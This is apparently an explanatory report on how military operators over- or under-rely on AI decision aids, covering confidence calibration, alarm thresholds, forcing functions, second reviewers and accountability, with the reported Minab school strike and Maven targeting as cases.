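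### Whether explanations are for engineers or operators

Wood argues that explanations in military AI mainly serve the engineers who design systems and investigate their faults. Many autonomous weapons use simple rules or no AI, and users need to know when these weapons will fail more than why. If a weapon operates without human oversight, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. An operator overseeing a weapon may not have time to read a complete explanation, and a shorter one may omit the factor that matters.

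Wood instead proposes pairing each system with a handler who knows it well, like a soldier with an assault dog. The handler cannot see into the dog's mind but can usually tell when it is about to misbehave, often better than an animal psychologist who understands dogs in general. Wood worries that explanations could lead commanders to assume that anyone who can read the screen can run the system, even without this familiarity. Commanders might also treat the existence of explanations as an ethical "check box".

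The time-pressure results support part of this argument, as does the other evidence that people with detailed displays often agree with the system more without rejecting more of its bad advice. The convoy experiment is the best evidence against it, because it found a benefit to operators during use, where Wood expects little. Participants had about an hour and a half of training and no long experience with RoboLeader, yet a brief reason for its advice prevented most of their wrong acceptances.

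Familiarity also has limits as a safeguard. A handler learns a dog's habits by seeing them many times, but a crew may never have seen a rare, serious error. Patriot crews in 2003 had been trained on their system and learned to trust it, but this did not help them recognise a Tornado that the system had classified as a missile. A software update can also make some of a crew's knowledge out of date overnight.

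Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what counts as an explanation. Wood cites the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 by USS *Vincennes* as a failure of teamwork that an explanation of the Aegis system's processing would not have prevented. That is probably right, but the altitude display that Admiral Crowe recommended afterwards is level 1 transparency, and it might well have helped. An operator mostly needs the evidence for a particular label, in a form that takes seconds to compare with other information, while an engineer needs to know how the software turned its inputs into that label.

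Wood accepts that explanations might improve a well-trained team, but the experiments don't show by how much, because almost all of the participants were students or other novices. A direct test would give crews with months of experience on one system the same set of right and wrong recommendations, with reasons for only half of the crews. If the crews caught the rare errors equally well with or without reasons, Wood's case would be much stronger.

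## Confidence displays, reliability figures and alarm settings

A crew with less than a minute to deal with track 27, the unidentified aircraft approaching an air base, may not have time to study the software's reasons for its label. A number beside the label takes a second to read. The crew could act at once if the number is high and use the remaining time to check if it is low. An alarm reduces the number to a warning or silence. Either can help, provided operators know what the number or the silence means.

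### Three kinds of number

An interface can tell the crew at least three different things about a "hostile" label:

| What the interface shows | Example | What the crew still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The aid's average reliability | "Hostile" labels were right 90% of the time in last year's exercises | Whether this label is one of the other 10% |
| Its confidence in this case | Hostile, 65% | Whether the data behind the figure are sound |
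| The age or quality of its data | Last transponder query 40 seconds ago, radar contact lost for 15 seconds | Whether newer data would change the label |

Average reliability helps commanders decide whether to use an aid, but the figure is the same for every label, so it can't help an operator identify the wrong ones. General warnings have the same limitation. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people read advice with various disclaimers attached. Their trust in it averaged 3.94 out of 5 and was generally high whichever disclaimer they saw. This doesn't prove over-reliance, since the advice may have deserved that much trust.

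A confidence figure varies from case to case, but the software calculates it from whatever data it has. A program given the outdated record of the school in Minab could have displayed a high confidence figure for a match between the building and a military target on file.

*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, argues that software should convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to the operator, and lists four sources of doubt in identification data. The evidence may be imprecise, as when track 27's speed fits both a bomber and an airliner. It may belong to a different aircraft, as probably happened with the military code received on USS *Vincennes*. Two sources may conflict. Or the aircraft may be something not on the software's list of possibilities.

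The method in the article's title lets software leave part of its belief uncommitted. Suppose the evidence on track 27 gives 40% support to "hostile" and 10% to "friendly", and the other 50% fits both equally well. If the software has to show a single figure, it can split the uncommitted half evenly and display "hostile, 65%". Another track might also show 65% with nothing uncommitted, because the remaining 35% firmly supports "friendly". One more radio call could settle track 27, but the evidence already collected on the other track conflicts, so the crew needs to find out which source is wrong. A single percentage hides that difference, although a crew in a hurry might not use two or three figures any better.

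### When a confidence figure is calibrated

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the aid is right. Of all the labels marked 80%, about 80% should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level:

$$\Pr(\text{label correct} \mid \text{displayed confidence} = c) = c.$$

Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence figure useful. Suppose two perfectly calibrated aids are each right 80% of the time. The first marks every label 80%, while the second marks half its labels 95% and the other half 65%. If a wrong acceptance is nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, the threshold for acting is 90%, so an operator with no other evidence could act on none of the first aid's labels but on half of the second's.

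Testers commonly measure miscalibration by sorting labels into groups by displayed confidence and averaging the gaps:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert a_k - c_k \rvert,$$

where group $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $N$ labels, $c_k$ is the displayed confidence and $a_k$ is the share that were right. Take 100 labels marked 95%, of which 85 are right, and 100 marked 65%, of which 75 are right. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 80%, which looks perfect, but the calibration error is 10 percentage points. The labels that most invite immediate action are the overconfident ones.

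A confidence figure that was calibrated in testing can be badly wrong in the field. One cause is a change in the base rate. If software learned to mark certain tracks "hostile, 80%" in exercises where 30% of aircraft were hostile, the same radar evidence justifies only about 16% on a night when 2% are hostile. Another cause is a gap in the training data. Software that must divide 100% among the aircraft types it knows can give one of them a high figure even when the aircraft is of a type it does not know. Jamming, new enemy tactics or a damaged sensor can also make the figure wrong, and the display may look exactly as it did in testing.

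Checking confidence figures also takes a lot of data. If a perfectly calibrated aid gives 95% confidence on each of 100 test cases, its observed accuracy will usually fall between about 91% and 99%. Data is usually scarcest for cases that resemble a real attack.

### "Friend" and "unknown" on a rifle

Some of the most relevant experiments concern combat-identification aids for infantry. A soldier points a rifle-mounted device at someone and sends a query. If that person carries a working friendly transponder, the device signals "friend". If no reply comes back, it signals "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a comrade whose transponder has a flat battery. "Friend" is therefore much more dependable than "unknown", so one reliability figure can't describe both.

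In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, Kogler (2003) tested a simulated combat identification aid with 12 US military police soldiers firing live ammunition. In each run, ten enemy and five friendly targets, distinguishable only by their camouflage patterns, popped up for three or four seconds at 75 to 200 metres. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light. They knew before each run whether they would have no aid, an aid described as 100% reliable or one described as 60% reliable. When they pressed a button, the aid played either "friend" three times or "unknown".

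The "60%" aid recognised three of the five friendly targets and gave "unknown" for the other two and all ten enemies. Every "friend" signal was therefore correct, 10 of the 12 "unknown" signals (83%) marked enemies, and the aid sorted 13 of the 15 targets correctly overall (87%). A soldier who took "60% reliable" to mean that 40% of "friend" signals were false would have been dangerously mistaken.

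With the perfect aid, the soldiers never shot at a friendly target in 180 appearances. Without an aid and in the darkest goggles, they shot at an average of 3.4 of the 5 friendly targets. With the 60% aid, they did about as well as with the perfect one in the clear goggles, but significantly worse in the two darker pairs. The soldiers reported relying mainly on their eyes when they could see well and mainly on the aid when they couldn't, so the 60% aid's two false "unknowns" did the most harm in poor light. The aids had no measurable effect on how many enemies the soldiers missed (about one in ten), and didn't slow them down.

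Kogler describes the shots at friends after a false "unknown" as misuse of automation, and warns that an unreliable aid could increase friendly fire. The data don't support that warning very well, because with the darkest goggles even the 60% aid led to significantly fewer friendly engagements than no aid. It's also unclear that the soldiers made a mistake. If a soldier can see nothing useful and "unknown" means an enemy 83% of the time, firing is the better choice unless shooting a friend is more than five times as bad as letting an enemy go. Many armies would say it is, but then they need to tell soldiers so. These soldiers were told only to shoot all enemies on sight and to minimise friendly engagements.

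Kogler's warning about field conditions is more persuasive. Dead batteries, lost antennas, damage and people without transponders could all make a system less reliable than it was in laboratory tests. A soldier told "100%" on the basis of those tests would have no reason to double-check what the system reports.

#### Does telling people the reliability help?

Kogler told every soldier the aid's reliability, so the experiment can't show whether this information helps. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested whether it does in 2009, with 24 people in a simulated combat task. The aid's reliability changed during the experiment, and only half the participants learned what it was. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) reprints their trust questionnaire, which asked separately whether participants could trust that blue lights indicated soldiers and that red lights indicated terrorists. Separate questions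 make sense when one signal is more trustworthy than the other.

Wang and colleagues measured reliance by how much a signal changed people's readiness to shoot. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that people who use an aid require different amounts of evidence after different signals, and the size of that difference shows how much weight they give the aid. A difference larger than the ideal indicates over-reliance, and a smaller one indicates under-reliance.

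The ideal cutoff follows from the threshold rule for acting on a label, with $p$ now the probability that a target is hostile given the aid's signal alone. The soldier should shoot if the target's appearance is at least $\beta^*$ times as likely for an enemy as for a friend, where

$$\beta^* = \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}.$$

With Kogler's 60% aid and equal costs, $\beta^*$ after "unknown" is 0.2, so the soldier should shoot unless the target looks more than five times as likely to be a friend as an enemy. After "friend", $p$ is zero and the soldier should not shoot, whatever the target looks like. As an aid's "unknown" becomes less reliable, $\beta^*$ rises and the soldier should require stronger visual evidence of an enemy before firing.

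In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than people who had to work it out. Those who trusted the aid's signals more also relied on them more, but participants' beliefs about its reliability didn't correlate with their reliance. Telling soldiers an aid's reliability in a briefing may therefore have little effect unless it changes how they treat each signal.

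Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson followed this up in 2011 by putting reliability information on the aid's display. They showed it as either a pie chart or a random mesh pattern, and either combined it with the identity signal or kept it separate. Participants tended to rely on the aid more appropriately when the display combined reliability with identity, perhaps because a soldier aiming at someone has little attention to spare for a second display.

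### Confidence that changes from case to case

Pilots have benefited from seeing a decision aid's confidence in the current case as well as its average reliability. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

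The pilots who were shown updated confidence information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. But some pilots reported that they always went against low-confidence advice, so they rejected it even when it was right.

Eighteen years later, Tatasciore and colleagues found no such benefit in a version of the uncrewed-vehicle task from the previous section. Each of 131 students completed 200 missions with an aid that was right 75% of the time. They had up to 25 seconds per mission and learned afterwards whether the aid and their own choice had been right. Half of the missions used the more transparent display. For 67 of the students, the aid also described itself as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students had correctly been told in training that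 the aid was right 90% of the time when "highly" confident and 60% when "somewhat" confident.

As usual, the transparent display improved accuracy by helping students accept correct advice, but it didn't help them reject wrong advice. Adding confidence information had no significant overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust. It also didn't make the transparent display more useful, although the researchers had hoped that a rating of "somewhat confident" would prompt students to study the aid's calculations.

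The students had clearly noticed the confidence labels, because when the aid was only "somewhat" confident, they took longer and rejected more advice, both wrong and correct. Their readiness to agree changed a lot (by 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations), but their ability to tell good advice from bad did not change significantly.

#### Why the two experiments disagree

| | McGuirl and Sarter | Tatasciore and colleagues |
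|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 instructor pilots | 131 students |
| Other work at the same time | Flying the aircraft | None |
| How often high-confidence advice was right | 89% | 90% |
| How often low-confidence advice was right | 25% | 60% |
| Form of the confidence information | A graph that kept updating | One of two phrases |
| Result of adding it | Fewer stalls, better estimates of accuracy | No overall effect |

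The most convincing explanation, which Tatasciore and colleagues emphasise, is the accuracy of the low-confidence advice. Suppose there are two options and the advice is split evenly between high and low confidence. With the pilots' figures, someone who followed all the advice would be right 57% of the time, but following the high-confidence advice and doing the opposite of the rest would raise that to 82%. With the students' figures, following all the advice gives 75%, and no rule based on confidence alone does better, because even "somewhat confident" advice is more likely to be right than wrong.

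That can't be the whole explanation, since the students had evidence of their own. Someone who would be right 70% of the time without help could reach 80% by following the aid when it was highly confident and deciding alone otherwise. The students moved towards this strategy but didn't gain from it, perhaps because everything they needed was already on the screen. A student who has worked out the fuel and travel times learns little from "somewhat confident", but a pilot may learn more from a confidence rating because he or she can't inspect the whole aircraft for ice.

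Tatasciore and colleagues also suggest that people depend more on confidence information when they are busy with another task. This is plausible for the pilots, but an experiment on graded alarms, described below, is a reason to doubt it. The moving graph may have mattered too, because a pilot who saw confidence drop after acting had a prompt to reconsider.

The 90% and 60% labels could be much more useful to a missile crew than they were to the students. If a wrong engagement is five times as bad as a miss, the threshold for firing is 83%. A crew with no other evidence should then act when the display reads "highly confident" (90%), and hold fire or check further when it reads "somewhat confident" (60%). A confidence display is mostly clutter if none of its levels would change what the operator should do, and a designer can check this in advance.

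Even a useful confidence display makes operators more likely to agree with the aid when the figure is high. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that this is a problem when the aid has missed something or lacks information, because its confidence will be wrong too. In their experiment, the transparent display did not reduce the effect of high confidence on operators.

### Where to set an alarm

An alarm compares a score, such as the probability that an aircraft is hostile, with a threshold and sounds when the score is higher. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but adds false alarms. Designers usually set the threshold low because a missed threat seems worse than a needless check.

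Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher, pointed out that operators can trust an alarm when it sounds without trusting its silence, and vice versa. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds. *Reliance*, a term Meyer uses more narrowly than usual, is taking no precautions when it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while missed events mainly reduce reliance, because operators who have noticed misses start watching the raw data themselves.

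A low alarm threshold tends to produce crews that ignore warnings but relax when there are none. A high threshold makes each warning believable, but how the crew behaves between warnings depends on whether it finds out about the misses. If it does, it will keep watching the radar. If misses are rare or discovered only later, the crew may learn from a run of accurate warnings to wait for the next one, which leads to errors of omission.

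In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe compared two alert thresholds. Student pilots kept a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would pass too close. In the first experiment, the two-level alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 aircraft. In the second, with 12 new pilots, a lower threshold produced 16 false alarms and 4 misses.

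The pilots did better at both jobs with the lower threshold. Their sensitivity to real conflicts rose from 1.89 to 3.38, and their tracking error fell by about 11%. This fits the idea that they could look away from the traffic display more safely when a silent alarm reliably meant there was no conflict. False alarms slowed their responses by about a second in some conditions, but not overall.

Wickens and Colcombe couldn't fully explain such a large gain in sensitivity, since the alert was only slightly better in the second experiment. They also cautioned against lowering thresholds much further. About half of the aircraft in their task were on a conflicting course, so roughly 70% of the alerts were true even at the lower setting. If the same alert were used where 2% of aircraft were hostile, only about 4% of its alarms would be true, and it would be understandable for a crew to ignore it.

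#### Graded alarms

A graded alarm has more than two levels, such as red for a likely threat and amber for a possible one. It ought to help operators save their fastest response for the most likely threats. Tatasciore and colleagues cite two 2014 studies by Wiczorek, Manzey and others in which graded alarms did better than two-level ones. They also cite Bartlett and McCarley, who gave people an aid for judging whether an image had more blue or orange dots. Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from showing how certain the aid was, whether as a rating, odds or a percentage.

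The pilots in both experiments by Wickens and Colcombe also tried a three-level alert, which brought no general benefit. In the first experiment it made tracking about 7% worse, mostly because of the visual version. These pilots had a demanding second task, so a heavy workload is not enough to make people benefit from graded information.

The middle alert level may have been the problem. In the first experiment, 48% of aircraft at that level were real conflicts, compared with 81% at the top level and 28% when the alert was silent. After a middle alert, pilots therefore still had to look at the display to find out whether the conflict was real. An amber warning is more likely to help if it calls for a different action from a red one. For track 27, amber could mean "call the civil controllers within the next minute" and red "prepare to engage while calling".

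#### The best setting for the team

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed systems in which a machine monitors a process and alerts a person, as in cockpits and power stations. They found that the best alarm threshold for the machine alone may not be the best one for the machine and the person together, because someone with too many alarms to check can give less attention to each.

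A simplified example shows why. Suppose 20 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile, the crew investigates only aircraft that set off the alarm, and its checks are always right. If the crew gets more alarms than it can check, it picks some at random and ignores the rest. The last three columns show how many hostile aircraft get through on average.

| Threshold | Hostile aircraft that trigger the alarm | False alarms | Errors if the machine acted alone | Missed if the crew can check 150 | Missed if it can check 50 | Missed if it can check 15 |
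|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 131 | 132 | 1 | 14 | 18 |
| Medium | 17 | 33 | 36 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| High | 12 | 3 | 11 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If false alarms and misses count equally, the high threshold is best for a machine acting alone and for a crew that can check only 15 alarms. A crew that can check 50 does best with the medium threshold. A crew that can check 150 does best with the low threshold, because it can clear all the false alarms and misses only one hostile aircraft.

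An engineer who tunes the software before knowing who will use it may choose the wrong setting, and adding or removing one operator can make a good setting bad. The crew can also handle fewer alarms during a raid, which is an argument for raising the alarm threshold when the screen fills up. But a higher threshold makes it less safe to assume that no alarm means no threat. If the software changes the setting automatically, it should notify the crew, or they may keep making that assumption.

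## Checks that operators must complete before acting

Operators can ignore even a well-designed display or alarm, so armed forces can also require them to complete a check before acting on a machine's recommendation. The operator may have to judge the case before seeing the recommendation, answer a question, consult a second source or get a second person's approval. Commanders can also hold the operator accountable for the outcome. These checks take time, and some make operators more reluctant to follow the machine even when its advice is correct.

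### Judging before seeing the advice

Software can hide its label until the operator has entered one. For track 27, the unidentified aircraft approaching an air base, the air picture manager would use the radar picture to choose "hostile", "friendly" or "unknown", and only then see the software's label. This makes the operator look at the evidence at least once, and gives them a reason to look again if the two labels differ. However, the operator has to spend time on an unaided judgement in every case, including the easy ones.

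Researchers call steps like this *cognitive forcing functions* because they interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, with examples such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test with AI advice. It analysed data from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it.

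| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | With a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on questions where the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

(The third row is a rough calculation from the other figures.)

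The forcing functions cut over-reliance by a quarter but left overall accuracy almost unchanged, because people also made more mistakes when the advice was right. In 100 decisions, they prevented about four wrong acceptances and caused about four other errors, which is a good trade if wrong acceptances do much more harm than the other errors. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether answering first is better than simply waiting. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also describes forcing functions as reducing reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions.

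Later evidence is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric violence risk with AI recommendations. None of the three forcing functions tested made participants less biased by the AI. The failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need forcing functions most.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice may work partly by making people attached to their own answer. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they saw the summaries first, and much less after they had formed an opinion from the reviews. Forming an opinion first therefore weakens the influence of good summaries as well as bad ones. When most advice is good, this loss can outweigh the protection against bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where the AI was right 75%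 of the time, people overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. A check that made these people more attached to their own answers would increase their more common error, which was rejecting correct advice.

In the West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues had cadets identify each aircraft before seeing any advice, which may partly explain the cadets' low rate of over-reliance. Operators who see the label and the track together could over-rely more often.

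### Answering a question before accepting

A simpler check requires the operator to confirm that the advice is right. This takes a few seconds, but an operator can easily confirm the advice without verifying it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that tested two reminders of this kind. Students simulated flying by keeping a cursor on a moving target, and watched gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. An automated aid announced most of the events and told the students what to do, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

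Some participants learned in training that they must verify every instruction, while others learned only that they could. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" with each instruction. On average, participants followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Neither the stricter training nor the prompt significantly reduced either error. Teaching people about automation bias did reduce the number of wrong instructions they followed, as the next section discusses.

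"Verify" appeared with both right and wrong instructions, and participants could press the button without looking at a gauge. A question is more likely to help if the operator can answer it only by looking at the evidence. An operator can click "yes" to "Have you checked this target?" without opening the image, but has to open it to answer "What is the date of the newest image, and what stands on the north side of the building?" But harder questions can cause under-reliance. *Engaging with AI* (2025) warns that questions may add complexity and lead people to overthink or rely too little on the system.

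#### Reflection machines and defeaters

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) proposes two more elaborate versions of these checks. A *reflection machine* is software that prompts the operator with questions about a recommendation, such as why the system made it, what else could explain the data and what the system may have overlooked. A *defeater* is a signal that gives the operator a specific reason to doubt the recommendation. The reason can be a problem with the underlying data (an *undercutting* defeater) or evidence for a different conclusion (a *rebutting* defeater).

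For the school in Minab, an undercutting defeater could have been the warning "this record is years out of date", and a rebutting one could have been the satellite image showing the playground. Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias, and Minab gives some support for this. If Cohen's sources are right, commanders received undercutting warnings and bypassed them. An image of a playground would have been much harder to dismiss as an administrative problem.

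Jovchevski and colleagues make a philosophical argument. They did not test reflection machines or defeaters, and they report no figures on how either tool affects people's acceptance of right and wrong advice. They do mention early work on reflection machines in medicine and public safety.

The article accepts that reflection machines don't suit decisions that people must make in seconds, that operators may ignore defeaters if there are too many, and that answering the machine's questions could become another form of rubber-stamping. To prevent rubber-stamping, it suggests unpredictable follow-up questions about the substance of what the operator wrote.

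Jovchevski and colleagues are less convincing on the objection that a reflection machine could itself miss the important problem and that the operator could rely on it too much. They reply that the machine presents questions instead of facts, so there is less for anyone to defer to. That reduces the danger of a false answer, but the machine could still omit an important question, and an officer who has answered five sensible questions about a target may assume that nothing else needs checking. The proposal also concentrates on acceptance. If officers must answer questions only when they accept a nomination, rejecting it becomes the easier option.

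### Consulting a second source

An independent second source can reduce both errors because it adds information as well as caution. In the earlier example of a quiet night when 2% of aircraft were hostile, agreement from a second source raised the probability that a "hostile" label was right from 28% to 88%. That gives an operator who was inclined to ignore a correct label a reason to act on it. If the second source disagrees, the two cancel out and the probability falls back to 2%, which gives an operator who was inclined to fire at an airliner a reason to stop.

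The time needed to check a second source depends on the source. Reading another gauge takes seconds, calling civil air traffic controllers may take half a minute, and getting a new satellite image can take much longer. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Putting the second source one click away may therefore reduce over-reliance more than a rule telling operators to look for it.

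Operators may still follow a faulty aid when they have a reliable source to check it against. In another of Skitka's experiments, the gauges and map were always right and on the same screen as the aid, yet participants followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while people without the aid missed only 0.18 of the same six. Participants with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

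Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who never look at contrary evidence from people who look at it and defer to the machine anyway. Making operators open the second source helps only the first group. To help the second group, the procedure must also specify what to do when the sources conflict, such as holding fire until a third source resolves the discrepancy.

### Adding a second reviewer

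Adding a second person did little to reduce errors in Skitka's experiment with the "Verify" prompts. In that experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors of both types as the students working alone.

If one person follows 54% of wrong instructions (3.25 out of 6), two people who check independently should both follow only about 29% of them. An improvement that large would almost certainly have shown up with 48 individuals and 48 pairs, so the second person was not an independent check. One reason may be social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when others share the task. Skitka cites a 1989 study in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes as people working alone.

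The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, and only the pilots could press the buttons. The experiment is therefore a fair test of having a busy colleague nearby, but a poor test of having a reviewer whose only job is to check. Skitka mentions a related study in which professional pilots in two-person crews also showed automation bias, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

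A stricter procedure would have the second reviewer judge the case without knowing what the first one decided. This would roughly double the staff time, and it would increase under-reliance if both reviewers had to approve. Suppose each reviewer independently accepts 90% of correct nominations and 40% of incorrect ones. If both must approve, they accept only 16% of the incorrect nominations, but they also accept only 81% of the correct ones. Sending disagreements to a third person would recover some of the correct nominations that were rejected, but it would take more time.

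#### When both reviewers read the same database

That calculation assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently, which they can't do if the mistake is in a record they both use. Suppose that 30 of 100 wrong nominations come from errors in the shared target database, and nobody who reads only that database can detect them. Each reviewer misses 40% of the other 70, and every reviewer must approve a nomination before a strike.

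| Who reviews the nominations | Wrong ones approved (of 100) | Right ones approved (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One person using the database | 58 | 90 |
| Two people using the database | 41 | 81 |
| Five people using the database | 31 | 59 |
| One using the database and one using new imagery | 23 | 81 |

For the last row, we assume that the person with new imagery misses 40% of all wrong nominations, whatever the cause. That person catches more wrong nominations than four extra reviewers reading the same record, and wrongly rejects far fewer valid ones. Even an unlimited number of reviewers using only the database would approve the 30 nominations with errors in the shared record.

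A weakness of the review process before the Minab strike was that the check against fresh evidence depended on someone first becoming suspicious. Albergotti describes several layers of human review for targets like this one. Military lawyers scrutinise the target list, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they normally send the target for a computer-vision review that compares satellite images over time. It is unclear whether anyone requested this review for the school, and the old record gave reviewers little reason to suspect a problem.

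Combining systems can make it harder to judge whether pieces of information are independent. Croxton reports that Maven has replaced several separate systems. An officer who now sees three matching items on one screen may not know whether they all come from the same report. But separate systems also have drawbacks. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 recorded them in a tool with no link to the target database. A better design would combine the information on one screen and show the source of each item.

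The United States had also begun building a more independent check. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that a Pentagon strategy launched in 2022 called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the program in 2025. A map of civilian activity could contradict a target record because people would have compiled it from different data and for a different purpose.

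### Changes after Minab

US Central Command (CENTCOM), the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relies largely on Bloomberg's reporting. Whether these changes would prevent a similar mistake depends mostly on whether they bring in new evidence.

| Change | When it adds an independent check |
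|---|---|
| Maven re-examines the intelligence behind a target | When it looks at more than the existing target record |
| Maven flags anomalies and inconsistencies | When it has a separate source that can contradict the record |
| Analysts get more open-source intelligence on civilian activity | Usually, because most of it comes from outside the target database |
| Staff review and refresh planned targets more thoroughly before a strike | When they get new images instead of rereading old reports |

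Using more open-source data is probably the most valuable of these changes. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. But public maps can be out of date, and an enemy could mark a barracks as a school to protect it. A mismatch should therefore lead to a closer look, but not automatically cancel the strike.

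AI checks on AI-assisted work may also lack independence. If the model that helped to nominate a building also reviews the nomination using the same images, it may well repeat its mistake. A different model would help if the first one had misread good data, but both can reach the same wrong conclusion if the data is wrong. People can also come to follow automated checks uncritically. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulation in which 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine during a fire when an automated checklist instructed them to, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist.

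Personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before it could do so. Now that it can, they have more reason to assume that an unflagged target is based on current intelligence, so the stale targets it misses could become more dangerous. CENTCOM could estimate how many it misses by having analysts check a random sample of unflagged targets by hand.

The Yeshiva World also reports that Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. Someone has to transfer each correction to the official record, or the next team may start from the same error. The published accounts don't include how often the new flags appear, how many are right or what officers do with them, so it is too early to say whether the changes have reduced over-reliance or under-reliance.

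### Holding operators accountable

People who expect to explain their decisions may check more carefully, although experiments suggest that the effect depends on what they are accountable for. Accountability itself takes little time, but the extra checking takes time.

In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, participants who were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer commission and omission errors than those who were accountable for the tracking task or for nothing. A commander who holds officers accountable for the number of targets they process should therefore not expect them to check better.

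Results for professionals are weaker. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested airline pilots in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, probably because they already felt accountable for flying safely. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots tend to feel responsible.

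*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a simulated combat-identification task with 52 students. Students with a 60% reliable aid made more identification errors than those with an 80% reliable one, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. This suggests accountability can compensate for a less reliable aid. The result does not show whether accountable students rejected more wrong advice, accepted more correct advice or looked harder at the targets.

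Accountability can also encourage people to do what their superiors want. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that anticipating a third party's preferences can make decisions worse. A targeting officer whose commander wants a high tempo may find it safer to approve a doubtful nomination than to explain a delay.

Paperwork can also lead to over-reliance or under-reliance. Over-reliance is likely to rise if officers must justify only their disagreements with the machine, because agreeing is then easier, and under-reliance is likely to rise if they must justify only their approvals. Under a fairer procedure, officers would give a short reason for either decision, and reviewers would later check a sample of both. If reviewers checked only failed strikes, officers would learn that wrongly rejecting a target never has consequences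 for them.

### How many reviewers a check needs

A required check is only as good as the time available for it. If a system makes $R$ recommendations an hour and a proper review takes $t$ minutes, the number of reviewers needed is

$$N = \frac{Rt}{60}.$$

If a system makes 1,000 recommendations an hour and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all requires about 84 people working without a break. Adding a second reviewer for every case raises the number to 167. Ten reviewers would have 36 seconds per recommendation, and the 30-second wait that Buçinca and colleagues tested would take up most of that time. Managers who require five-minute checks but supply only ten reviewers are in effect ordering them to skip the checks.

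Actual strike rates are lower. US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Checking each target for half an hour would take 63 people working eight-hour shifts. That is a small number compared with the more than 100,000 personnel who use Maven, although most of them are probably not trained to assess targets.

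The shortage is more serious among specialists. CENTCOM's civilian-harm team reportedly shrank from ten people to one. In an eight-hour shift, ten specialists could have spent almost five minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while one specialist would have had about 29 seconds each. But many of these targets were fixed sites that the military had known about for years. Staff could have reviewed them long before the war, so the pace of the first day does not explain why nobody reviewed them properly.

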